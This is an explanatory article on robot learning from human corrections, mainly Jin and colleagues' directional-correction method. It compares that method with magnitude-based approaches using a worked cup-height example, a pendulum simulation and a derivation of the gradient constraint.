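# Learning a Robot's Objective from the Direction of Human Corrections

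## What a robot learns when a person corrects it

Learning from corrections is a branch of robotics in which a person teaches a robot by changing its motion while it moves. The person might push an arm lower or nudge a steering control, and the robot uses the correction to revise its estimate of what the person wants. Most methods use both the direction and the size of the correction. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that uses only the direction, and proved that the estimate still converges under certain assumptions.

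Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, describe a robot moving someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. It carries the mug so high that the mug would break if it slipped, so the person pushes the arm down. Traditional controllers treat that push as a disturbance. The arm yields but returns to its old height once the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the mug arrives. Bajcsy and colleagues argued that the push is information that the robot's description of the task is probably wrong, and that correcting the description would keep the mug low for the rest of the trip.

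### Features, weights and the planned motion

This description is an objective, or cost function, which is a formula that gives every possible motion a score, with lower scores being better. Much of the literature instead uses a reward, which is the same formula with its sign reversed, so higher scores are better. Engineers usually build the formula out of features, which are measurable properties of a motion. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), a plain-language account of the mug research, lists distance to the table, to the human and to the goal. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts.

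Jin and colleagues write the objective as

J(θ) = Σₜ θ·φ(xₜ, uₜ) + h(x_end)

where xₜ is the robot's state at time step t, for instance its position and velocity, and uₜ is the control input, the command to its motors. φ is the list of feature values at that moment and θ is the list of weights. The dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The sum runs over the whole motion. The last term, h, is a fixed charge on where the motion ends, such as the squared distance from a goal, and in the basic version the robot does not have to learn it.

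A motion planner turns the weights into a trajectory, a sequence of states and control inputs. It needs a model of the robot's dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and input. The planner uses this model to predict where a candidate sequence of inputs would take the robot, scores the result, and adjusts the inputs to lower the score until small changes stop helping. This may find only a local minimum, a motion that scores better than similar ones but may not be the best overall. Jin and colleagues require only a local minimum. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* that planners such as CHOMP and TrajOpt optimise an objective that someone else has to supply. The learning method supplies that objective. If it raises the weight on height above the table, the same planner will produce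 a lower path.

There are good reasons to use a weighted sum. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, repeat Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument from 2000 that linear objectives keep the computation feasible and that engineers can build any nonlinearity into the features. People can also read a list of weights. Methods that rule out regions of possible weights, as the directional method does, depend on the geometry that linearity provides. However, somebody must choose the features beforehand. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot arm arriving on a factory floor to attach chair legs, and doubt that anyone will have programmed it with features for chair orientation or leg attachment.

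### A robot that chooses one number

Take a robot that carries a cup across a table and has only one thing to decide: the height u at which it carries the cup, in units of 10 centimetres. Its objective is

J(u) = θ₁u² + θ₂u + (u − 1)²

The two features are u² and u. The last term is the fixed goal, which pulls the cup towards a height of 10 cm, perhaps because the cup has to land on a tray at that height. A positive θ₁ penalizes each extra centimetre more the higher the cup goes. A negative θ₂ reduces the penalty on height.

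The planner has an easy job here. The slope of the cost is 2θ₁u + θ₂ + 2(u − 1), and at the lowest point the slope is zero, so the robot plans

u = (2 − θ₂) / (2 + 2θ₁)

(This holds as long as θ₁ is greater than −1; otherwise the curve has no lowest point.)

The robot does not know the person's weights, θ* = (0.5, −0.5). These weights give 2.5/3, or 0.833, so the person wants the cup carried at about 8.3 cm. The robot starts from the guess (1, 0), which gives 2/4, or 0.5, so it carries the cup at 5 cm. Under the person's objective, where lower is better, the robot's plan scores 0.125 and the height the person wants scores −0.042. The minus sign has no significance, since only comparisons between scores matter. The person can see that the cup is too low without knowing any of these numbers.

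### Judging a motion without knowing its weights

In their problem statement, Jin and colleagues assume that the user can tell whether a motion is the desired one, even though the user may be unable to write down θ* or demonstrate the motion it implies.

The first half is an old idea. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify the reward function for driving well. In practice, engineers adjust the weights on these factors until the behaviour looks right.

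Experts are not very good at tweaking reward functions. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed that practitioners tended to judge single steps, although the learning algorithm optimises the total reward over a whole run. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set the eight reward weights of a simulated lunar lander to match a colleague's preferences. Five of them worked without a measure of how well their weights agreed with the colleague's choices. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and landers trained on their final weights touched down on the pad in 20% of runs. The six who had the measure still averaged 44 adjustments, and their landers reached 63%. With groups this small, the difference between 20% and 63% is very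 imprecise, and the large number of adjustments in both groups is better evidence that the task is hard.

Even recognising good weights is hard. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants picked the better of two finished reward functions, and 55% of those who saw only the functions did no better than chance. Judging behaviour is a different task, which Jain and colleagues compare to using a search engine. Hardly anyone could name the best web pages for a query, but people can easily say which of the results on the screen is better.

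Psychologists disagree about how well people know the weights they give to different attributes in everyday decisions. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people choose between hypothetical schools and then state how heavily they had weighted each attribute. Stated weights correlated only 0.34 to 0.54 with the weights inferred from their choices. Even perfect self-knowledge would not have produced a correlation of 1. In the first study, simulated choosers who followed their stated weights exactly reached 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the real people. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found better self-knowledge, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for choices between homes to rent and 0.57 for films. Around half the participants in the home studies relied on a single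 attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowers the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82.

The claim that people do not know their own weights is therefore too strong, but they may still be unable to state them in the form a robot needs. Participants in these experiments rated attributes on familiar scales, such as 0 to 100. A robot needs coefficients in the units of its own features, and these can differ greatly in size, as they do in the lunar lander's standard reward function. Someone may know precisely how high they like a cup carried and still not know what value to enter for θ₁.

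### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

If people cannot enter the weights, they have to teach them to the robot another way. Mehta and Losey describe three, using the chair factory as an example. In a demonstration, the worker guides the robot's arm through the whole job of attaching a leg. In a preference comparison, the worker watches two motions and chooses the better one. In a correction, the worker changes a motion the robot is already making, for instance to fix only the angle of the leg. Which method suits which user depends on reliability and effort.

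A correction implies that the new motion is better than the one it replaced, but not that it is the best the person can imagine. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) make this point explicitly in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. A correction is also ambiguous because it can change several things at once. When someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table edge, takes a longer path and changes posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) observe in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that a robot can fit the correction while attributing it to the wrong change. With the cup robot, lifting the cup changes both u and u², so the robot cannot tell from one push which of their weights was wrong.

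In a magnitude correction, the robot learns from both the size and the direction of the person's push, while in a directional correction it learns only from the direction. If a push raises the cup by 3 cm, the robot uses "up by 3 cm" in the first case and just "up" in the second, though the person's hand may do exactly the same thing in both. Magnitude methods generally shift the weights in proportion to the change in the features. The directional method discards all the weights that contradict the direction of the push.

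### One robot, one user

Roboticists call the aim of this learning value alignment, which for a robot with a single user means that the robot pursues the same objective as its user. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the concern to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that anyone using a machine they cannot easily interrupt should make sure its purpose is the one they actually want. The paper formalizes the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameters of that reward at the start (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), so the robot has to learn them as the two interact.

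The robot should help the person get what they want without adopting that want as its own. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that sees its owner wants coffee in the morning should help the owner get some, but should not want a cup itself. The robot's aim is always to score well on the person's reward, and learning only improves its estimate of that reward. Because the definition covers only one user, it leaves out conflicts between people and does not address whether what the user wants is good for anyone else.

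A robot can "match" a person in a weaker sense, by performing about as well, or in a stronger sense, by learning the person's weights. Suppose the cup robot ends up with the weights (0.2, 0), which are not the person's. It then plans a height of 2/2.4 = 0.833, exactly what the person wants, so its behavior on this task doesn't reveal the difference. But if the tray is moved up to 20 cm, the fixed term becomes (u − 2)², and the person's weights call for 15 cm while the robot's give 16.7 cm. Abbeel and Ng's method guarantees the weaker match, with performance close to the expert's by the expert's own standard, but it may never recover the expert's reward function. Jin and colleagues aim for the stronger match, in which the robot's weights approach θ*.

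### From demonstrations to directions

Early methods learned from demonstrations that a person gave once, before the robot started learning. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. Jin and colleagues note that if the demonstrations turn out to be uninformative or too far from optimal, people have to record new ones and retrain the robot. They add that good demonstrations are hard to give on a machine with many joints, because the teacher has to move all of them consistently in space and time.

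Corrections eased that demand in the 2010s. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) brought *coactive learning* to robot arms. In this approach, the user only has to improve slightly on the trajectory the robot proposes. Jain and colleagues tested it on grocery checkout tasks and proved a bound on regret, the average gap in score between the robot's motions and the best ones. The bound shrinks at the same rate as for methods that require optimal demonstrations. The 2016 version added household chores and let users improve a trajectory by picking a better one on a touch screen or by moving one point of the path by hand.

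In that work the robot did better on its next attempt. Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot update its weights and plan again while the person was still pushing, to improve the current attempt. They tested this with ten participants on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, moving closer to the table, and going around a laptop instead of over it. Participants spent less effort and less time intervening than with an arm that returned to its old path after a push.

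Jin and colleagues released their preprint in 2020 and the journal version in 2022. They objected that earlier correction methods required a person to choose the size of each correction carefully, and required the robot to construct a full intended trajectory from one brief push before it could learn anything. They meant to remove both problems by ignoring the size. Newer work looks for information elsewhere in the interaction. Ngui and colleagues let people move the objects on the table instead of changing the robot's motion. Wang and Fitzgerald, using 876 corrections from 120 people, also learn from when a person decides to step in.

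## Deciding whether to use the size of a correction

Magnitude methods shift the weights in proportion to the change in the features, so a bigger push usually shifts the weights further. This helps the robot if people give bigger pushes when more is wrong, and misleads it if they don't.

### How magnitude methods learn

In Jain and colleagues' 2013 version of coactive learning, the robot starts with every weight at zero. For each task, it samples a set of possible trajectories, scores them with its current weights and proposes the best. The user accepts this trajectory or supplies a better one. The robot then subtracts the features of its own trajectory from those of the user's and adds the difference to its weights.

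Jain and colleagues' score is a reward, so for a cost the sign flips:

θ_new = θ_old − β · (φ(corrected) − φ(original))

Here φ(corrected) and φ(original) are the feature values summed over each whole trajectory, and β is the step size, a positive number that an engineer chooses. If the correction increases a feature, the person probably minds that feature less than its current weight implies, so its weight in the cost goes down. Jin and colleagues print the rule with a plus sign even though they minimise J, which would move the weights the wrong way. The sign is probably a misprint, because the rule brought the robot close to the desired motion in their experiment.

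Jain and colleagues ask the user for a slight improvement, meaning that the user's trajectory must, on average, close some fixed fraction of the gap in score between the robot's trajectory and the best available one. Their analysis also allows for corrections that fall short. Assuming more than this is risky. They also tested a method that treats every correction as optimal. On a scale where 1 means that the top-ranked trajectory was the one an expert rated highest, that method averaged 0.45 on grocery checkout tasks, while coactive learning averaged 0.89.

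Five users then trained a real Baxter robot on ten checkout tasks. They needed about three re-rankings and two hand corrections per task, which took 5.5 minutes on average. They relied more on hand corrections on difficult tasks, because moving the arm let them fix one bad point precisely.

Bajcsy and colleagues had a harder problem, because their robot received a force rather than a better trajectory. They assumed that people are noisily rational, meaning that a person is more likely to apply a push the better its consequences are, but sometimes makes mistakes. To use this assumption directly, the robot would have to compute the best future behaviour for every possible set of weights, which is too slow while someone is holding the arm. Instead, the robot first turns the push into an intended trajectory, a guess at the full motion the person wanted. It then compares the features of that trajectory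 with those of its own plan.

This leads to the same update rule. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, write the reasoning out for a cost. The robot picks the weights θ that minimise

θ·φ(corrected) − θ·φ(original) + (1/2β) · ‖θ − θ_old‖²

The first two terms favour weights under which the corrected trajectory scores better than the original, and the last term penalises moving away from the old weights. Setting the gradient of the expression to zero gives the update rule above. The step size therefore determines how much one correction influences the new weights, relative to everything the robot has learned before.

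Bajcsy and colleagues' robot repeats the update at every time step during a push, so a long push changes the weights more than a short one of the same force. Participants did not find this robot any easier to predict than one that never learned. One said that after a hard enough push, the learning robot would sometimes "fall into another mode and then do things correctly". The cycle of planning, pushing and updating was still in use in 2023, when *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* described it for a cost function.

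The cup robot shows how much depends on the two numbers, the size of the push and the step size. It starts with weights (1, 0) and carries the cup at 5 cm, while the person wants about 8.3 cm. Suppose the person lifts the cup by 3 cm. The feature u² rises from 0.25 to 0.64, and u rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With a step size of 1, the new weights are (0.61, −0.3), and the robot next plans a height of 7.1 cm. Other pushes and another step size give these heights:

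| Upward push | Next plan, step size 1 | Next plan, step size 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 7.1 cm | 5.5 cm |
| 6 cm | 12.5 cm | 6.1 cm |
| 8 cm | 25.0 cm | 6.7 cm |

With the larger step size, only the gentlest push helps. The 6 cm push raises the robot from 5 cm to 11 cm, a height the person likes better, but the robot overreacts and plans a motion worse than its original one. With the smaller step size, even the 8 cm push helps, although it raises the robot to 13 cm, which the person likes less than 5 cm. Whether a correction improves the motion therefore doesn't determine whether the robot learns something useful from it. However, the robot learns slowly with the smaller step size.

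### Guessing the intended trajectory

A real arm follows a path with many waypoints, and a person usually corrects one of them, so the robot has to guess what should happen to the others. The cup robot doesn't have to guess, because it chooses a single height.

In Zhang and Dragan's method, the robot picks the path closest to its original one that passes through the corrected waypoint and keeps the same start and end points. Which path it picks depends on how it measures closeness.

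If the robot measures the change to a path by adding up the squared distance at each waypoint (the ordinary Euclidean measure), only the corrected waypoint moves. Jain and colleagues interpreted corrections this way, which suits paths with a few widely spaced waypoints but puts a sudden jerk in a smooth path. If the robot instead measures how much the velocity changes, the correction spreads along the whole path and fades out in a straight line towards both ends. Bajcsy and colleagues used a similar measure based on acceleration. If a person raises the middle waypoint of a five-waypoint path by 3 cm, the heights change by 0, 0, 3, 0 and 0 cm under the Euclidean measure, and by 0, 1.5, 3, 1.5 and 0 cm under the velocity measure. If the feature is total height along the path, it increases by 3 under the Euclidean measure and 6 under the velocity measure, so the same push moves the weight twice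 as far under the velocity measure.

For this reason, Zhang and Dragan had to tune the step size separately for each measure. They then simulated 25 scenes for each combination of number and type of objects, with a user who always corrected the waypoint furthest from where it should be. Spreading the correction widely led to better motions in simple scenes, but it could mislead the robot in cluttered ones. There, a correction meant for one object also moved the path relative to other objects, and the robot changed the weights for those objects too.

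They also ran a study with 26 students, who taught a seven-jointed arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop. Each student gave up to five corrections with each measure. The velocity measure led to lower costs overall, clearly in one of the two scenes but only marginally in the other. Students also said that the paths it produced were closer to what they had in mind. The researchers showed everyone the optimal trajectory beforehand, so the study tests how well people could convey a known motion, not whether the robot could learn the students' own preferences.

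The best way to spread a push therefore depends on the scene, and the robot has to choose one before it learns anything. The directional method avoids this choice because it needs no intended trajectory. Zhang and Dragan had suggested that future methods might not need one.

### How large a correction can be

Even with a perfect guess at the intended trajectory, the person can still push too far. Suppose the cost is a round bowl, so that a motion's cost is its squared distance from the best motion. The robot is at distance d from the bottom, and the person applies a correction of length m at an angle α from the direct line to the bottom. The new squared distance is

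d² − 2dm·cos α + m²

A correction of length m brings the robot closer to the bottom only if m is less than 2d·cos α, where d is the robot's distance from the bottom and α is the angle between the correction and the best direction. If the correction points straight at the bottom, it must be shorter than 2d, since anything longer leaves the robot higher on the other side. A push of 0.5 therefore helps when the robot is 1 away from the bottom, where the limit is 2, but does harm when the robot is 0.2 away, where the limit is 0.4. Poor aim lowers the limit, so a correction 60 degrees off the best direction must be shorter than d.

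Jin and colleagues' main argument against using size is that the range of helpful sizes shrinks towards zero as the robot improves, so corrections become harder to give just when the robot has almost learned the task. A directional correction only has to point within 90 degrees of the steepest way down, and this range does not shrink.

The cup robot has the same problem. At 5 cm, any upward push shorter than 6.7 cm brings the cup closer to the best height, 8.3 cm. At 8 cm, the push has to be shorter than 0.67 cm. Suppose the robot has reached the weights (0.5, −0.4), which give 8 cm, and the person lifts the cup by another 3 cm. With the cautious step size of 0.25, the robot next plans a height of 9.1 cm, which is further from 8.3 cm than 8 cm was.

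However, this assumes that people push just as hard when the error is small. *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) models a person's push as proportional to the robot's error in position and velocity. If that is right, the problem mostly goes away. A person who always pushes 0.8 times the remaining distance stays below the limit at both d = 1 and d = 0.2, provided their aim is off by less than about 66 degrees. The problem returns if people cannot push gently enough, for instance because a stiff arm does not respond to a light touch. If someone's smallest possible push is 0.1, even a perfectly aimed correction does harm once the robot is within 0.05 of the best motion.

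So a lot depends on how well people control the size of their corrections, and the robotics work has surprisingly little direct evidence about this. Bajcsy and colleagues recorded how much effort people used, but not whether each push suited the error it was meant to fix. The students in Zhang and Dragan's study moved an arm whose motors cancelled its weight, so they had to choose a position rather than a force. Losey and O'Malley (2018) say in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* that guiding an arm with many joints perfectly is challenging, but they rely on earlier work for this claim. In Jin and colleagues' trial with 17 novices, the size of a correction depended on how long someone held down a key, which has more to do with timing than with force.

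Jain and colleagues observed that users found it harder to correct waypoints in a simulator than by moving the robot's arm. Zhang and Dragan told half of their students to correct the waypoint with the largest error and let the other half choose freely. Those who chose freely got better results, which suggests that people have a reasonable sense of where to intervene. Neither finding shows how well people judge how far to push. The claim that people will over-correct near the goal is plausible, but the argument for it is mainly geometric.

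### The pendulum test

Jin and colleagues tested the argument on a simulated pendulum that has to swing from hanging down to standing upright. Its objective has four features, each with a true weight of 0.5: the angle, the squared angle, the squared angular speed and the squared motor torque. A program took the place of the person and applied a small torque at a random moment in each swing, in whichever direction would lower the true cost.

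The magnitude method spread each correction over the rest of the motion and updated the weights with a step size of 0.0002, which Jin and colleagues chose because it performed best. They ran it with corrections of three sizes:

- At 0.00125 the robot learned fastest, but after about 30 corrections its motion suddenly got worse.
- At 0.001 there was no such jump. The robot arrived at the desired motion, but with weights that differed from the true ones.
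- At 0.0008 learning was stable but slow.

The directional method found the true weights in all three cases and needed fewer corrections.

At 0.001 the robot reached only the weaker kind of match, with the right motion but the wrong weights. Jin and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees for magnitude methods cover only the robot's performance, so they do not rule out this outcome. The sudden failure at 0.00125 is what one would expect from over-correction, which is Jin and colleagues' tentative explanation.

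The test is not decisive. The largest correction was only 56% larger than the smallest, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that magnitude methods are very sensitive. But for corrections this small, making the push 25% larger has nearly the same effect on the weights as making the step size 25% larger. The failure at 0.00125 may therefore only show that the step size was too large for that push. The test did not include the obvious remedy of reducing the step size as learning goes on. The corrections also came at different random moments for each of the three sizes, so some of the difference between the curves could be due to chance.

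More importantly, the program did not behave like a person. Its corrections stayed the same size throughout, which is the worst case for a magnitude method, whereas a person might make smaller corrections as the pendulum's motion improved. Their directions were always right, which is the one thing the directional method requires. The program also kept correcting when the motion was almost perfect, because it used only the sign of the slope, however small the slope was. A real person would stop once the swing looked right. Jin and colleagues note that in their experiments the motion usually settled before the objective did, so a person would not have given some of the corrections that led the robot to the exact weights. The test shows that a fixed correction size combined with a fixed step can fail, but not how often this would happen with people.

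### What direction alone leaves out

Jin and colleagues describe their requirement as less restrictive than that of the magnitude methods. This is true if the cost is convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. A convex cost always stays on or above the straight line that its slope predicts:

J(u + a) ≥ J(u) + ∇J(u)·a

Here a is the correction and ∇J is the gradient, the list of slopes of the cost with respect to each control input. If the corrected motion has a lower cost than the original, then ∇J(u)·a must be negative, so the correction points in a direction that lowers the cost. The directional method can therefore use every correction that a magnitude method can, and many more.

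This can fail with other costs. Suppose a robot carries a cup past the left side of a laptop, but the person would much prefer the right side and drags the arm all the way across. The corrected motion is better than the original, so this is a valid magnitude correction. But the first few centimetres bring the cup closer to the laptop and make the motion worse, so the directional method would draw the wrong conclusion and discard the person's own weights. Obstacles and nonlinear dynamics often produce costs of this kind. A robot that may be on the wrong side of an obstacle therefore needs the size of the correction to interpret it correctly.

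Jin and colleagues also slightly overstate what the magnitude methods require when they say that each correction has to improve the motion. Jain and colleagues require this only on average, and in their analysis an occasional over-correction only weakens the guarantee. Jin and colleagues relax their own condition similarly, by letting the robot average several corrections before it updates.

The allowed corrections make up half of all possible ones, so someone who pushes at random gets the direction right half the time. If a robot has only one thing to decide, such as the height of a cup, each correction is a choice between "up" and "down" and provides little information. Compared with magnitude methods, ignoring size gives little protection when the robot is far from the best motion and much more when it is close. On a round bowl with two dimensions, a random push of length 0.5 improves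 the motion 42% of the time when the robot is 1 away from the bottom, which is close to half. When the robot is 0.2 away, such a push never improves it.

### Treating size as noisy evidence

The size of a correction can add a lot of information to its direction. Someone who lifts a cup from 5 cm to 8 cm has almost shown the robot the height they want. If the robot uses only the direction, it will need several more corrections to learn that height. Even if people's hands are unreliable, the distance they move something still roughly indicates how much they want it to change.

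Losey and O'Malley's 2018 paper takes this view. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard way of estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the person's weights. The measurement is the list of features of the corrected trajectory, which the filter treats as the features the person intended plus some random error. The update has the same form as before, except that a matrix called the gain replaces the fixed step size. For a single weight that does not change over time, the gain is

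K = P·H / (H²·P + N)

where P is the robot's uncertainty about the weight, H is how strongly the feature responds to a change in the weight, and N is the amount of noise in the person's corrections. If all three are 1, the gain is 1/2 for the first correction. That correction reduces the uncertainty, so the gain falls to 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. If the person is clumsier and N is 9, it starts at 1/10. The robot still uses the size of every push, but it reacts less when the person is unreliable and less again when it has already learned a lot. The pendulum test lacked exactly this kind of safeguard. In the full version the gain does not have to fall all the way to zero, because the filter allows for some drift in what the person wants.

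The filter also tracks what the robot is unsure about. If a push away from a laptop also moves the arm away from a table, the ordinary update teaches the robot to avoid both. With the filter, the robot can be confident that it should avoid the laptop and still be unsure about the table.

Losey and O'Malley tested this in simulation with 48 arrangements of a laptop, a table and a starting position. Their simulated user moved only the waypoint with the largest error, which breaks the filter's assumption that errors are random and balanced. Over 100 runs, the filter still learned more accurate weights and produced better motions than the ordinary update, whose step size they had matched to the filter's average gain. This is encouraging, but no people took part. The filter also assumes that the person is aiming for the best possible motion. If someone deliberately nudges the arm only part of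 the way, the robot may infer that they want only a small change. Jin and colleagues' pendulum test compared their method with the fixed-step rule, not with this filter, so it does not show that discarding the size of a correction is better than modelling the noise in it.

*Learning User Preferences from Corrections on State Lattices*, by Wilde, Kulić and Smith, takes a middle course. A user redraws part of a mobile robot's path on a map, and the robot records only that the user prefers the new path to the old one. It then looks for weights that fit all the preferences recorded so far, rather than shifting its weights in proportion to the change. If several sets of weights fit, it chooses those that give neighbouring parts of the map similar values. In simulations on a map of a university campus, 20 corrections were enough to produce paths similar to the best ones, although many of the learned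 weights differed from the true ones.

This approach has no step size to set incorrectly, but a correction that goes too far can still cause errors. If a person lifts the cup from 5 cm to 13 cm, the robot records that 13 cm is better than 5 cm. That is false under the person's own objective, so the robot rules out the correct weights. It would have kept them if it had recorded only that the cup should go higher than 5 cm.

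## Turning one correction into a constraint on the objective

If the robot records only that the cup should go higher than 5 cm, it can still rule out half of the candidate weights. Jin and colleagues convert the direction of each correction into a linear inequality that the person's weights must satisfy, and the robot discards any weights that don't.

### The assumption about the person

The method assumes that each correction points downhill on the person's own cost:

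−∇J(u, θ*)·a > 0

Here u is the list of control inputs in the robot's planned motion, ∇J(u, θ*) is the gradient of the person's cost at that motion, and a is the correction. Doubling a doubles the left-hand side without changing its sign, so the inequality does not depend on the size of the correction. The plan and the correction are both known, so θ* is the only unknown.

With the guess (1, 0), the cup robot plans u = 0.5, or 5 cm, and the person pushes up. A tiny upward push changes the feature u² at a rate of 2u = 1, the feature u at a rate of 1, and the fixed term (u − 1)² at a rate of 2(u − 1) = −1. The person's cost therefore changes at a rate of θ₁ + θ₂ − 1. Since the push is supposed to lower that cost, the rate must be negative:

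θ₁ + θ₂ < 1

The person's weights (0.5, −0.5) add up to 0 and pass. The weights (1, 1) fail, as they should, because they call for a height of only 2.5 cm.

In general, the inequality is

h·θ* + b < 0

where each entry of h is the rate at which the push changes the total of one feature, and b is the rate at which it changes the fixed final charge. (Jin and colleagues also use the letter h for the final charge itself, but from here on h means the list of rates.) This list is close to the change in features that magnitude methods use to shift the weights.

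A real motion has many inputs, and a brief correction changes only those at one time step. The list a therefore has the person's correction at that step and zeros everywhere else. The assumption is more demanding than it looks, because the push has to lower the cost of the whole motion if the robot carries out its later inputs as planned. Someone pushing an arm away from a laptop is probably thinking about where the arm is now, and may not foresee that the push would make it miss the tray two seconds later.

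The person also has to stop correcting once the robot's motion is the best under θ*, because all the slopes are then zero and no push can satisfy the inequality. If the cost has several local minima, Jin and colleagues require all the corrections to aim for the same one. A person who steers the robot to the left of an obstacle in one round and to the right in the next could violate this requirement, even if either route would be fine.

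### Following a push through the rest of the motion

The cup robot chooses only one height, so the slope of its objective is easy to calculate. The slope is harder to calculate for a longer motion because an early push changes every later state, and the features depend on those states.

Suppose that the cup starts on the table and the robot raises it in two moves, u₀ and u₁, again in units of 10 cm. The height is x₁ = u₀ after the first move and x₂ = x₁ + u₁ after the second. The tray is at a height of 1, and the objective charges for height on the way and for effort:

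J = θ_height·x₁² + θ_effort·(u₀² + u₁²) + (x₂ − 1)²

If the robot guesses that both weights are 1, its best plan is to raise the cup by 2 cm and then by 4 cm.

A little extra lift in the first move raises both x₁ and x₂. The slope of the cost is 2θ_height·x₁ + 2θ_effort·u₀ + 2(x₂ − 1), which comes to 0.4θ_height + 0.4θ_effort − 0.8. An upward push during the first move therefore gives

θ_height + θ_effort < 2

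A little extra lift in the second move raises only x₂. The slope is 0.8θ_effort − 0.8, so an upward push gives

θ_effort < 1

The same push rules out different weights depending on when the person makes it. By the second move, the robot can no longer change the height x₁, so a push at that point gives no information about how much the person minds height along the way.

Jin and colleagues carry out this calculation for any robot with differentiable dynamics. Close to the planned motion, a straight-line approximation can stand in for the dynamics model f:

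δxₜ₊₁ = (∂f/∂xₜ)·δxₜ + (∂f/∂uₜ)·δuₜ

The symbol δ marks a small change, and the two fractions are tables of slopes. The starting state is fixed, so δx₀ = 0. Stacking these equations for all the time steps gives one large linear system,

Aᵀδx = Bᵀδu

where A holds the slopes with respect to the states and B those with respect to the inputs. A has ones along its diagonal and only zeros below it, so it always has an inverse. The robot can therefore solve for δx, the effect of any small change in the inputs on all the later states.

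The resulting change in cost is δJ = C·δx + D·δu, where C and D are the slopes of the cost with respect to the states and the inputs. Substituting the solution for δx gives the gradient:

∇J = BA⁻¹C + D

The weights appear only in C and D. Because the cost is a weighted sum of features, its slopes are weighted sums of the features' slopes, with the same weights. A and B come from the dynamics and do not contain the weights at all. The gradient is therefore linear in the weights, even if the robot's dynamics and the features themselves are highly nonlinear:

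∇J = H₁θ* + H₂g

Here g is the slope of the fixed final charge with respect to the final state, and the robot can calculate H₁, H₂ and g from its own plan. Multiplying by the correction a gives the two parts of the inequality, h = H₁ᵀa and b = aᵀH₂g. In the two-move example, H₁ has the rows (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.8), one for each move, and the timing of the push determines which row becomes h.

The system gets large quickly. Jin and colleagues' simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has 13 numbers in its state and plans 50 steps ahead, so the main block of A is 650 by 650. The robot can avoid inverting this block by building H₁ and H₂ one time step at a time, as Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) showed in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*. Each new step adds a few rows and requires multiplying by a small matrix, which would be 20 by 20 for the quadrotor's seven features.

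That earlier work used the same matrices to learn from part of an optimal motion. If a motion is optimal, its slopes are zero, so each observed step yields equations in the weights. These narrow down the weights much faster than the single inequality a correction yields, but they require someone to produce an optimal motion. To give a correction, a person only has to see which way is better.

The cup robot's fixed term, (u − 1)², sets the scale of its weights. Jin and colleagues also allow objectives without a fixed term. Doubling every weight in such an objective doubles the cost of every motion and leaves the best motion unchanged. In that case b is zero for every correction, so θ* and 2θ* satisfy the same inequalities and the robot can learn only the ratios between the weights. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which applies the directional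 idea to safety limits, sets the weight of one feature to 1 for this reason.

### Why the boundary passes through the current guess

The boundary of a cut is the set of weights for which h·θ + b is zero. The robot's current guess always lies on it. The planner chose the motion by minimising the cost under that guess, so the slopes of that cost are all zero at that motion, and multiplying them by any push gives zero. This also holds if the planner found only a local minimum, because the slopes are zero there too. In the first example, the weights in the guess (1, 0) add up to 1, which puts the guess on the boundary. In the two-move example, the guess (1, 1) lies on both boundaries.

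The argument fails if the planned motion is at a physical limit, and Jin and colleagues' derivation does not include such limits. Suppose the cup cannot go below 6 cm. With the guess (1, 0), the robot then plans a height of 6 cm, although the cost would keep falling if the cup could go lower. A downward push at 6 cm is in the direction that lowers this cost, so it does not rule out the guess, and the robot might plan the same motion again.

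Without such limits, every correction removes part of the remaining set, because its boundary passes through the robot's current guess, which lies inside that set. The correction determines the boundary's tilt. If the guess is close to an edge, some tilts may remove very little, so the robot picks its next guess near the middle of the remaining set.

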